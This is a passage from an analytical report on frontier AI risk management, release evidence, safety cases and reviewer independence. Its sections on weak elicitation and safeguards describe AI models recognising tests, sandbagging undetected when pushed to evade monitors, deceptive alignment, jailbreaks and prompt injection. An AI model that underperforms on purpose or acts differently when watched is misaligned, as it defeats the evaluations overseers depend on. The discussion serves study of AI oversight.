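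| Manage 1.4: document residual risk | Microsoft requires a written recommendation that covers the remaining risk; Anthropic issues risk reports | Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low"; OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 had become easier to trick into answering high-risk requests, and that it had adjusted the refusals |
| Govern 2.3: executives take responsibility | OpenAI names its chief executive, Anthropic its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft its executive officers for AI governance; xAI does not state who makes the final decision | In its account of GPT-6.2's threshold levels, OpenAI wrote only that "we determined" them |

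The companies do reasonably well on outcomes that require an action, such as consulting an assessor or naming a decision-maker. They do much worse on risk tolerance. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" describes the conclusion it wants its committee to reach, but an outsider can't use it to work out how much risk the company would refuse to accept. Microsoft's "low or medium" has the same problem unless readers know what would count as high.

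The outcomes also don't specify how good a review must be. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to fix a weakness before launch, which is more than Measure 1.3 requires. A brief check by two OpenAI employees from another team might also have met that measure. So a company could claim all six outcomes even if its review was poor.

### Where company frameworks are more specific, and where they are narrower

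The companies' rules on catastrophic misuse are far more specific than NIST's. No subcategory in the AI RMF describes an ability so dangerous that a developer must stop or add protection. OpenAI's framework does, and it gives rough figures for what counts as severe harm. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known weapons and new ones. An engineer with only the AI RMF would know to look for safety risks but would have to invent the thresholds and the definition of severe harm.

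The companies have also gone further than NIST in dealing with uncertainty. NIST cautions that when an organisation can't measure a risk properly, it should not infer that the risk is either high or low. This is logical but gives little help to someone who has to make a decision by a deadline. OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards to GPT-5 despite the uncertainty.

NIST also covers risks that are not catastrophic. In Measures 2.10 and 2.11, it asks organisations to examine privacy risks, evaluate fairness and bias, and document both. Most frontier safety frameworks do not address discrimination. Companies usually handle these issues in their product reviews, as Meta does, so anyone comparing a company with the AI RMF has to look at those reviews as well as the frontier framework. Someone who read only the framework would think the company more negligent than it is, while relying on a general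 statement of AI principles could make it seem more careful than it is.

There is a good argument for keeping the frontier frameworks narrow, since a committee that must consider pandemics, biased hiring and copyright in the same meeting may handle none of them well. NIST's guidance allows this. Under Measure 1.1, organisations start with the most significant risks and document any that they will not or cannot measure. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that they also justify the omission. OpenAI partly does this by publishing its criteria for tracking a risk, but the criteria don't show that anyone at the company has measured the excluded risks elsewhere.

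The companies offer least on input from the people a system affects, a subject NIST raises several times. Govern 5.1 calls for policies to collect and use feedback from people outside the development team, and the Playbook suggests ways for affected people to contest a bad outcome or opt out. But Measure 1.3 calls for consulting affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The organisation sets that tolerance, so it also decides how much to consult them.

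The hospital could consult the people affected by inviting patients to try the chatbot and report problems. Such consultation is much harder for a model that might help somebody start an epidemic, because an epidemic could affect everyone. Companies have mostly turned to specialists instead. SecureBio can test whether a model assists with dangerous biology, but it has no mandate to decide for the public how much of that risk to accept.

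### What international risk standards add

NIST's framework borrows many of its definitions from the International Organization for Standardization, or ISO, which publishes standards agreed by consensus among experts and national bodies. Ziosi and her co-authors, a team led from the University of Oxford, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta against ISO's standards, not NIST's framework. They concentrated on ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. They also drew on the standard for medical devices for comparison.

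Under these standards, an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates them against criteria it has chosen and then treats them. The frontier frameworks include versions of most of these steps. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies often left out the reasoning that connects them, including how they defined risk, why they set a threshold where they did, and what a test result implied about the severity and likelihood of harm.

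Anthropic's biology decision for Fable 5.2 illustrates the last of these gaps. To turn the graders' low feasibility scores into a risk estimate, someone would have to estimate how many teams might attempt such a weapon, how much the model would raise their chance of success and how many people could die. To use invented figures, if the model raised the yearly chance of an attack by one in 10,000, and the attack would kill a million people, the model would add 100 expected deaths a year. A company's own figures might not be much better than these, and a precise number built on guesses can mislead people more than an honest verbal judgement. But a company that declines to give numbers can still explain which of these quantities it thinks are low, and why. Ziosi and colleagues accept either qualitative or quantitative criteria, but ask companies to justify their choice.

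ISO 31000 makes top management accountable for managing risk and a separate oversight body accountable for checking that management does so. OpenAI's board committee looks like such a body. Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies varied widely in how clearly they defined these relationships, and that most did not address whether the people responsible would have enough staff and money. Without enough staff, a safety committee can't check very much before a launch, even if it has full formal powers.

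The standards fared worse in other respects. They are abstract, their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind, and ISO reviews them only every five years. By contrast, Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 of its policy in under five months of 2026. Ziosi and colleagues also credited the companies with practices that the general standards rarely or never include, such as stress-testing by outsiders and procedures for reporting serious incidents. But a company that can revise its rules in a few weeks to fix a bad test can also relax a standard that its next product would fail.

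Ziosi and colleagues recommended combining the two approaches by applying ISO's discipline to the companies' thresholds. Companies would specify in advance what an evaluation could lead to, including withholding a release, and would explain how, if at all, they weigh residual risk against expected benefits. These proposals are reasonable, but the study compared written policies from 2025 and could not establish how carefully anyone followed them. Some of the policies have since changed. Anthropic reorganised its policy around risk reports in February 2026, and these reports now give an overall judgement of risk, which partly addresses the criticism about linking test results to harm.

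### What would make "aligned with NIST" false

NIST sets no acceptable level of risk in the AI RMF, issues no certificate for following it and does not enforce it. It also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable. A company that calls its review "aligned with NIST" could therefore have achieved all 72 outcomes and kept records of each, or could have only used the names of the four functions in a presentation.

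A company's claim to be aligned with NIST would be hard to disprove, as OpenAI's and xAI's published rules show. If OpenAI made that claim about its Preparedness Framework, it could cite its chief executive for Govern 2.3, its committee and outside testers for Measure 1.3, and its release procedure for Manage 1.1. A critic would do better to start with Measure 2.6, which requires residual risk to stay within the company's tolerance. But OpenAI's tolerance requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, and its own committee decides when they do, so a model is within tolerance more or less by definition once the committee is satisfied.

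Only OpenAI's internal records could still disprove its claim. They might show, for example, that the committee found the remaining risk too high and the chief executive launched anyway. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish those records, so an outsider would need a leak, a legal demand or the company's cooperation to see them.

A similar claim by xAI would be easier to test. Its August 2025 document, also called a Risk Management Framework, sets a limit of fewer than one in 20 for how often a model answers restricted queries on dangerous subjects. If an independent tester ran the same queries and the model answered one in 10, xAI would have exceeded its own tolerance, and a claim to have achieved Measure 2.6 would be false. Govern 2.3 is harder to check because xAI does not state in the document who makes the final decision. Readers cannot tell whether the gap is in the company's governance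 or only in its paperwork.

A company's claim to align with the NIST framework would be more useful if it listed the version used, the outcomes achieved, the evidence for each, and the outcomes left out. The claim might look less impressive, since most companies would have to admit gaps, but a journalist or customer could pick an item and check it.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate covers

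Companies that want stronger evidence than their own claim to align with the NIST framework can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside body examines the organisation and can refuse the certificate, whereas NIST does not examine or certify companies.

The certificate applies to a management system, though, not a model. Ziosi and colleagues say standards of this type govern an organisation's overall processes, with risk management as only one component. An auditor would check whether the company has assigned responsibilities, follows its procedures and reviews them, but would not decide whether Fable 5.2 had reached Anthropic's higher biology threshold or whether a 66% refusal rate on hazardous prompts was good enough for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could keep its certificate and still make a bad decision about a particular launch.

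NIST hosts a table that matches AI RMF subcategories with parts of ISO/IEC 42001, some more closely than others. The table matches risks from other companies' products with ISO's provisions on suppliers and allocating responsibilities, which clearly address similar issues. But it matches Govern 5.2, which is about building outside feedback into a system's design, with a provision on operation and monitoring. A company could monitor a system closely without asking the people it affects for feedback, so even a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would need separate evidence for some of what NIST asks.

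Certification still gives a buyer such as the hospital some assurance that the supplier has a process for handling complaints and failures, which matters over a contract of several years. The hospital should check which parts of the supplier's business the certificate covers, and it would need other evidence that the model is safe for patients.

### The draft successor

On December 9, 2026, NIST released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment and described it as the successor to the AI RMF 1.0 (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the White House had used in September for an executive order and an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

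NIST's illustration of the new framework keeps the four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so companies that have organised their work around them can probably continue to do so. The version number, 2.0, still suggests larger changes, because NIST changes the first digit only for major revisions. The revision has also come early, since NIST's plan in 2023 was to hold a formal review by 2028.

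One of the instructions behind the revision is public. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note that NIST added above its *Executive Summary* (2023). In version 1.0, the clearest target is Govern 3, which covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the teams that manage risk. The instruction might also affect Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, and the section on information integrity in the generative AI profile. The instruction does not mention privacy, and none of the six outcomes on release decisions depends on the subjects it lists.

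The instruction would therefore make little difference to how OpenAI or Anthropic decides whether a model is too dangerous to launch. It could matter more for ordinary products. Frontier frameworks already leave most social harms to other processes, and the AI RMF has been one of the few general documents critics could cite when those processes fell short. If NIST narrows its guidance on those harms too, critics will have less to cite.

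NIST is also drafting guidance that relates more closely to the companies' thresholds. On November 24 it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to assess uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using these systems. Companies currently design their own uplift studies and rely heavily on the results in decisions about biological weapons. Shared methods would make it easier to compare developers' findings, though each company would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

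## What evidence would show that a system is safe enough to release

A standard of evidence specifies how strong the support for a conclusion must be before someone acts on it. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is worse than wrongly deciding a debt. A company releasing an AI model needs a similar standard for concluding that the risk is low. It also needs to know who bears the burden of proof. If tests are still inconclusive a week before launch, the company waits if it has to show that the risk is low, but launches if others have to show that the model is dangerous.

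Under the proposal in *Affirmative safety* (2024), regulators could require developers of high-risk AI to give positive evidence that they understand how their systems work and have safeguards that keep certain risks below acceptable levels. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments decide how much of each kind of harm is tolerable and that developers show their models stay within those limits.

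Companies have no consistent rule for handling uncertain evidence. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with tighter and looser safeguards, Anthropic was unsure about both of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but it resolved the doubt in opposite directions. It assumed that the model had reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, because it could not say with full confidence whether it had. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, although it held that judgement "with some uncertainty". Anthropic reduced the practical effect of this inconsistency by keeping the tighter limits on biology research that it had introduced with the previous model.

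### "We found no danger" and "there is no danger"

A company can search a model for dangers and miss some that exist. In the same system card, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. That statement could be true whether Anthropic had looked for an afternoon or a year. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find such a jailbreak if one existed.

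Suppose, as an invented example, that experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model could help somebody build a weapon. A thorough test would catch 90% of such models and a hasty one only 30%, and neither ever raises a false alarm. The chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 2% if it passes the thorough test, but only to about 15% if it passes the hasty one. In either case the company could truthfully report that it had found nothing, so readers need to know how thorough the test was.

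### The argument that the model cannot do the harm

*Safety Cases* (2024) groups the arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. Developers can argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried (inability), that protective measures would stop it (control), or that it could cause harm but would not (trustworthiness). They can also rely on the judgement of AI advisers they have reason to trust (deference). When companies review weapons risk, they mostly argue from inability, and fall back on a form of control when they can no longer show inability.

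*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how an inability argument works. The developer lists the capabilities that would make serious harm possible, treats each as a red line, and provides evidence that the system crosses none of them. Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 has this form, and it needs five premises:

1. A team developing a new weapon would be held back mainly by a lack of rare expertise.
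2. Anthropic's tests measure whether the model can supply that expertise.
3. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
4. The model did not hold back because it recognised a test.
5. The results fell below the threshold.

A model could help a weapons team a great deal without replacing its missing specialist, which is a problem for the premise about rare expertise. In the September card, a model reaches CB-2 only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts, so a finding of "below CB-2" doesn't rule out such help. In June, Anthropic judged that the previous model, Mythos 5, was also below CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It still thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

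The tests gave mixed evidence. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers among 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in this field on an automated task that involved designing RNA sequences. On another task, the model was better than a specialised protein model used on its own at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly. Anthropic had described both tests as "necessary but insufficient" signs of danger, so high scores were not enough to put the model over the threshold.

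The decision depended much more on exercises with people. In one, biologists with doctorates worked alongside AI specialists for 16 hours on a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But experts in this and other exercises found that the model rarely had new ideas, played down real obstacles, and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. These are serious weaknesses in a weapons adviser, but they are the impressions of a few people who did not always agree. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero out of four.

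Tests also lose value as models improve. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), reported that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates a dangerous model from a merely good one. Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied instead on its staff's experience with the model and on measures of how fast the company's research was progressing.

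Another test measured whether the model could run a campaign to manipulate people. A version without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but a test can never stop a release if the company accepts low scores as evidence of safety and treats high ones as inconclusive.

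Weak elicitation is a failure to draw out everything a model can do. For much of its work with human experts, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspected that some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses were more pronounced in it, which modestly lowered the company's confidence in the result. Scores also depend on how much time and how many tokens, the units of text that models process, the tester allows. On the RNA task, Anthropic first gave Mythos 5.1 two hours and a million tokens. When it allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied graded reports of earlier attempts, the model improved on every measure.

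The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a similar effect in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers said that without a cap on tokens, the models would have succeeded too often for them to reliably estimate the length of task the models could handle. An attacker can use more tokens than the testers did, and can wait for better tools. Mowshowitz expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2, and is not convinced that Anthropic's method would predict when.

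It has become harder to defend the assumption that a model does not hold back during evaluations. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that, when pushed to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations ("sandbag") without being detected. Because OpenAI prompted this behaviour, the result is not evidence that the model would sandbag unprompted, but it leaves less assurance that a developer would notice if it did. Anthropic's report that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 therefore does not establish that none occurred.

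### The argument that safeguards prevent the harm

A company that can't show inability can argue that its safeguards will prevent the harm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) justifies Fable's general release in this way. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic has relied on this kind of argument for several models, and it needs four premises:

1. The safeguards cover every practical route to the dangerous ability.
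2. They stop nearly all determined attempts.
3. The company will notice the attempts that succeed and respond before they cause serious harm.
4. The safeguards remain as strong after release as they were in testing.

Coverage is difficult because filters are only one of the barriers. Anthropic lists filters that screen conversations as they happen, controls on who can get an exemption, payments for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). A thief with the weights could run the model without any filters. The safeguards argument therefore depends on computer security as well as the chatbot's refusals, and a company can't publish much detail about its security without helping thieves.

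When a company tests its own safeguards, the people who define a dangerous request often also define a realistic attack. If they didn't think of a way to disguise a request when they built the filter, they may not think of it when they test the filter either. Outside testers bring different ideas. SecureBio, for example, found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI then fixed. Anthropic used outside testers for some of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, but Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the model's card.

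Readers can also miss bad results that a company does disclose. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that the models and their safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic had reported this, but without emphasis and beneath a reassuring headline. Simula noted similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

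The safeguards argument is weakest for the harms that companies most want to prevent, because a rapid response limits those harms much less effectively than others. If criminals use a model to write malicious software, the company can close their accounts, and defenders can repair the flaw it exploits. But if a model has given somebody a workable method for making a pathogen, that person still has the method after the company closes the account.

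Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said at the June launch that the company had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring riskier work such as virology and toxicology. That may well have been the right decision, but tests of the June filters were no longer evidence about the filters in use. The company needed new tests to support the conclusion that the model was safe enough.

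For known weapons, Anthropic believes that its measures make the risk of catastrophe "low, but still not negligible".

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 300 dangerous requests and it refuses all of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, the tester sets that chance equal to 5%:

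(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01

A chatbot that handles 300 test requests without a failure could still fail about 1% of the time, or up to 10,000 times in a million similar requests. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures.

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Failures that rate would produce in a million uses |
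|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To support a claim that a system's failure rate is at most one in a million, a company needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total.

A company can afford to run three million test exchanges if they are short. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so three million exchanges with 500 tokens in and 1,000 out would cost about $132,000. Longer tasks in which the model wrote a million tokens would cost $40 each, or $120 million for all three million.

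The calculation also rests on assumptions that often fail in practice:

- *The trials are independent.* If the 300 requests are rewordings of ten basic questions, they may be worth little more than ten trials. Ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 26%.
- *The test requests resemble real ones.* Ordinary users stumble on failures by chance, but attackers look for them and share what works.
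- *The grader notices every failure.* If the grader misses half of them, the upper limit after 300 apparently clean trials doubles to about 2%.
- *The tested system is the released one, and it behaves the same way in tests and in use.* A new filter or a model that recognises tests would break this assumption.
- *The company did not tune the system on the test.* If engineers fix each failure and rerun the same 300 requests until all of them pass, the final score says little about the next 300.

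Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

The same calculation applies to expert panels. None of the three chemistry experts who assessed Mythos 5.1 gave it the top rating, which meant its help was comparable to a world-leading expert's. Even if Anthropic had picked the three at random, that result would be compatible with up to 63% of such experts giving the model that rating.

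Engineers who need very low failure rates usually combine tests of components with an analysis of how the components could fail together, because testing alone would take too long. Demonstrating the aerospace limit of one failure in a billion hours, for example, would take about three billion hours of running without a failure, or some 340,000 years. AI developers can try a similar approach. If a model's trained refusals and an outer filter each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same attempt only once in a million. About 3,000 trials of each layer without a failure would then support a claim that would otherwise need three million trials of the whole system.

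The weak point here is also the assumption that the layers fail independently. A request disguised as ordinary vaccine research might fool both the model and the filter, in which case the filter adds almost no protection. A company that relies on layers needs to test them against the same attacks, both separately and together.

### Safety cases

A release decision depends on many premises, and statistics can support one of them. A safety case connects these premises. According to AISI, it needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claim.

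A safety case needs a precise claim, as OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity shows. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets the threshold if it can exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems, as GPT-6 Astra could, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A safety case that a model is below the threshold must rule out both abilities. It must also define "many", because a model that broke into three such systems might or might not qualify.

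The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Many reports would leave that second assumption unstated. The chapter's limitations section includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

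This structure lets a critic attack a particular step. Anthropic's third claim is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It supports this with four narrower claims, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and direct assessments of their alignment. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. If a model could fool the alignment assessment, earlier models might have fooled it too, and the company's good experience with them would be weaker evidence.

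Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argued that AI developers should learn more from safety assurance in the aerospace, nuclear and car industries, which have long used safety cases. The paper works through a safety case covering weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only while it expects scrutiny. The advice makes sense, but engineers in those industries can usually inspect a design and explain why a part will hold, while AI developers still have to infer much of what a model will do from its behaviour in tests.

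In its early plans for safety cases, AISI considered capability tests sufficient evidence of safety for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause them. It expected more capable models to need different evidence. Anthropic's "much less clear" judgement in June suggests that this change has already begun for biological weapons.

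### STREAM and the studies that score system cards

None of these arguments can persuade an outsider who can't see how the company ran its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. STREAM stands for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat, how the test was built, how testers drew out the model's ability, the results, the comparison with human experts, and the interpretation.

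Several of the criteria address the weak premises. A company should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. It should also report how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements about them. If a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues would let the company leave it out of the public report, as long as the company shows it to an independent body and publishes a statement from that body.

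STREAM covers question-and-answer benchmarks, not red teaming or uplift studies. It rates the reporting of a test, not the quality of the test, so a company could score well by describing a poor test in full. The description would still be useful, because readers could see that the test was poor.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored each one separately, then all three researchers settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met in full. Individual tests met fewer, with OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly meeting 11 of the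 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's five of 19.

None of the three companies said concretely what would have proved its conclusion wrong, gave an example question, or fully explained how it had drawn out the model's ability.

The missing details could change a reader's conclusions. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they chose one answer per question. On a harder version, in which models had to pick every correct answer, SecureBio later found an improvement that the easier version had not shown, with o3 scoring 44% and o1 35%.

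All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they judged the companies by a standard that did not exist when the reports came out. The sample was also small and favourable to the industry, since they chose companies that already published more than most. The results are therefore better evidence of what the leading companies left out in 2025 than of how companies compare now. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives human baselines, numbers of attempts and the scores that count as "notable". But Mythos 5.1 exceeded several of those scores without crossing CB-2, so those scores did not determine the decision.

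Larger studies have had to use cruder methods. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used a group of AI programs to collect the public documentation for 50 models and score its completeness by consensus, for less than $3 in total. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The biggest gaps were in coverage of deceptive behaviour, false statements and child safety.

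The method doesn't measure whether a documented test was any good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a similar score for benchmark reports, which has a further problem because it is a plain average over 28 fields. Leaving out a very important detail lowers the score no more than leaving out a trivial one.

A company's score for one product may also be a poor guide to its others. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports a manual check of 14 popular image and video generators for information about child safety, including sexual abuse material. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to the topic. Several widely used generators had no public card, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine. xAI, which makes Grok Imagine, was one of the top scorers in the 50-model study. Without a card, outsiders have nothing to assess, though the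 generator may still have safeguards.

Two other studies also found that developers tend to make general statements about safety rather than report test results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the cards of models whose weights anyone can download. Cards for 256 models mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but safety sections often warned only that a model might produce harmful content, without describing the tests or the failures observed. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* covers an index of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had developers who had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

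### How the burden compares with that for a drug or an aircraft

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use, mainly through controlled trials in people. An aircraft maker must show an aviation authority that its design meets published safety standards. In both cases the seller has the burden of proof, and a regulator keeps the product off the market if the evidence falls short. By contrast, the developer of a frontier AI model usually writes the standard itself, judges the evidence and decides what to do about any doubt.

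Even a strict approval system can't prove that a product is harmless. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a particular side effect, that side effect could still affect one patient in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. They also depend on honest data. McCaslin and colleagues cite the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker, Merck, obscured worrying evidence about heart risks for five years before the drug left the market.

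Developers can reasonably reply that AI has no settled tests. A drug trial has a defined disease, dose and outcome, while a general-purpose model can do many things, including some its developer has not thought of. Even *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which favours putting the burden on developers, accepts that safety cases for such models may not be straightforward. If regulators demanded the certainty of a drug trial now, companies might spend years perfecting tests that measure the wrong thing. This is a reason not to copy the drug rules, but it does not justify launching a model when in doubt, because without a reliable test for a danger, a company has no good evidence that the danger is absent.

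Delaying or restricting a model can also do harm. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that its models had already helped defenders secure critically important software and were speeding up the development of new treatments. A filter can block a biologist's harmless question, and a delayed release can leave a hospital's software vulnerable for longer. The release decision should take these harms into account, although the company that estimates them also profits from an early launch.

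Developers can reduce both kinds of harm by releasing a model in stages. A few thousand vetted users might produce a million monitored uses, and the company can learn far more about ordinary failures from those than from 300 test prompts. This works when the company can see a failure and recover from it, as with faulty code or bad advice. It works much less well for a biological attack, because the first failure could be catastrophic. It also doesn't help once a company has published a model's weights, because it can't recall the copies. In these cases, the company needs the evidence before release.

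## What makes a reviewer independent

The person who judges a company's evidence may have reasons to prefer one answer. A reviewer is independent to the extent that those reasons are absent. Independence covers at least five separate arrangements, and a reviewer can have some of them without the rest.

### Five parts of independence

- *Employment.* If the developer employs the reviewer, it also decides on promotions and can end the job.
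- *Payment.* A firm with its own staff still depends on its client's fee, and on the client hiring it again for the next model.
- *Scope.* Whoever chooses the questions can leave out the awkward ones. A reviewer whose contract covers only biological weapons has no occasion to report that the model leaks personal data.
- *Access.* A reviewer may need the model without its filters, the records of earlier tests, and enough time to use both. Whoever grants these can limit what the reviewer is able to find.
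- *Publication.* An honest report does little for the public if the client can keep it private or cut the worst pages.

Reviewers who have access to a company's internal data often can't publish all the evidence. The evaluation group METR, for example, had access to internal data for its autumn review of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before publication.

Suppose that two weeks before a developer plans to launch a chatbot, a reviewer concludes that its biology filters are too weak. What happens next depends on who the reviewer is.

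A safety team would report the finding to the company's decision-makers. Its members know the model well and might have found the weakness months earlier. But their managers set their tasks, and the company decides whether to make the problem public.

An internal audit unit consists of employees who check whether the company's controls work and report to the board. It would check whether the safety team had run the tests that the company's rules require and whether anyone had acted on the results, but it probably wouldn't attack the filters itself. The directors would receive its report even if the chief executive objected, but they could withhold it from everyone else.

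A hired firm can be frank with its client, but its contract may let the client control publication, and the firm knows it could lose next year's work to a more lenient competitor. Taxpayers fund government institutes such as Britain's AISI, so AISI doesn't have to worry about losing clients. But it tests models by agreement with developers, so a company could refuse to provide an unfiltered version or deliver one three days before launch. Governments also have their own interests, such as attracting AI companies or using their models for defence. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator that the White House controls.

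The table shows the usual arrangement for each reviewer. Individual contracts and laws can change it.

| Reviewer | Employer | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls access | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Developer | Developer | Managers | Developer's managers | Developer |
| Internal audit unit | Developer | Developer | The board, on the chief auditor's proposal | Developer, with the board's backing for the auditors | Developer's board |
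| Hired firm | The firm | Developer | The contract | Developer | The contract |
| Government institute | The state | Taxpayers | The institute, within what the developer agrees to | Developer, unless a law compels it | The institute, subject to its agreement with the developer |

The developer controls access in all four cases, and would still do so if someone else paid the reviewer. Only a contract the developer can't easily get out of, or a legal power to demand records, would change that.

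### What "third party" leaves out

In product certification, the first party makes the product, the second party buys it, and a third party has no stake in either side. By this definition, a hospital that tests a supplier's chatbot is a second party, and a testing firm that hopes for repeat business from the supplier is at best an imperfect third party.

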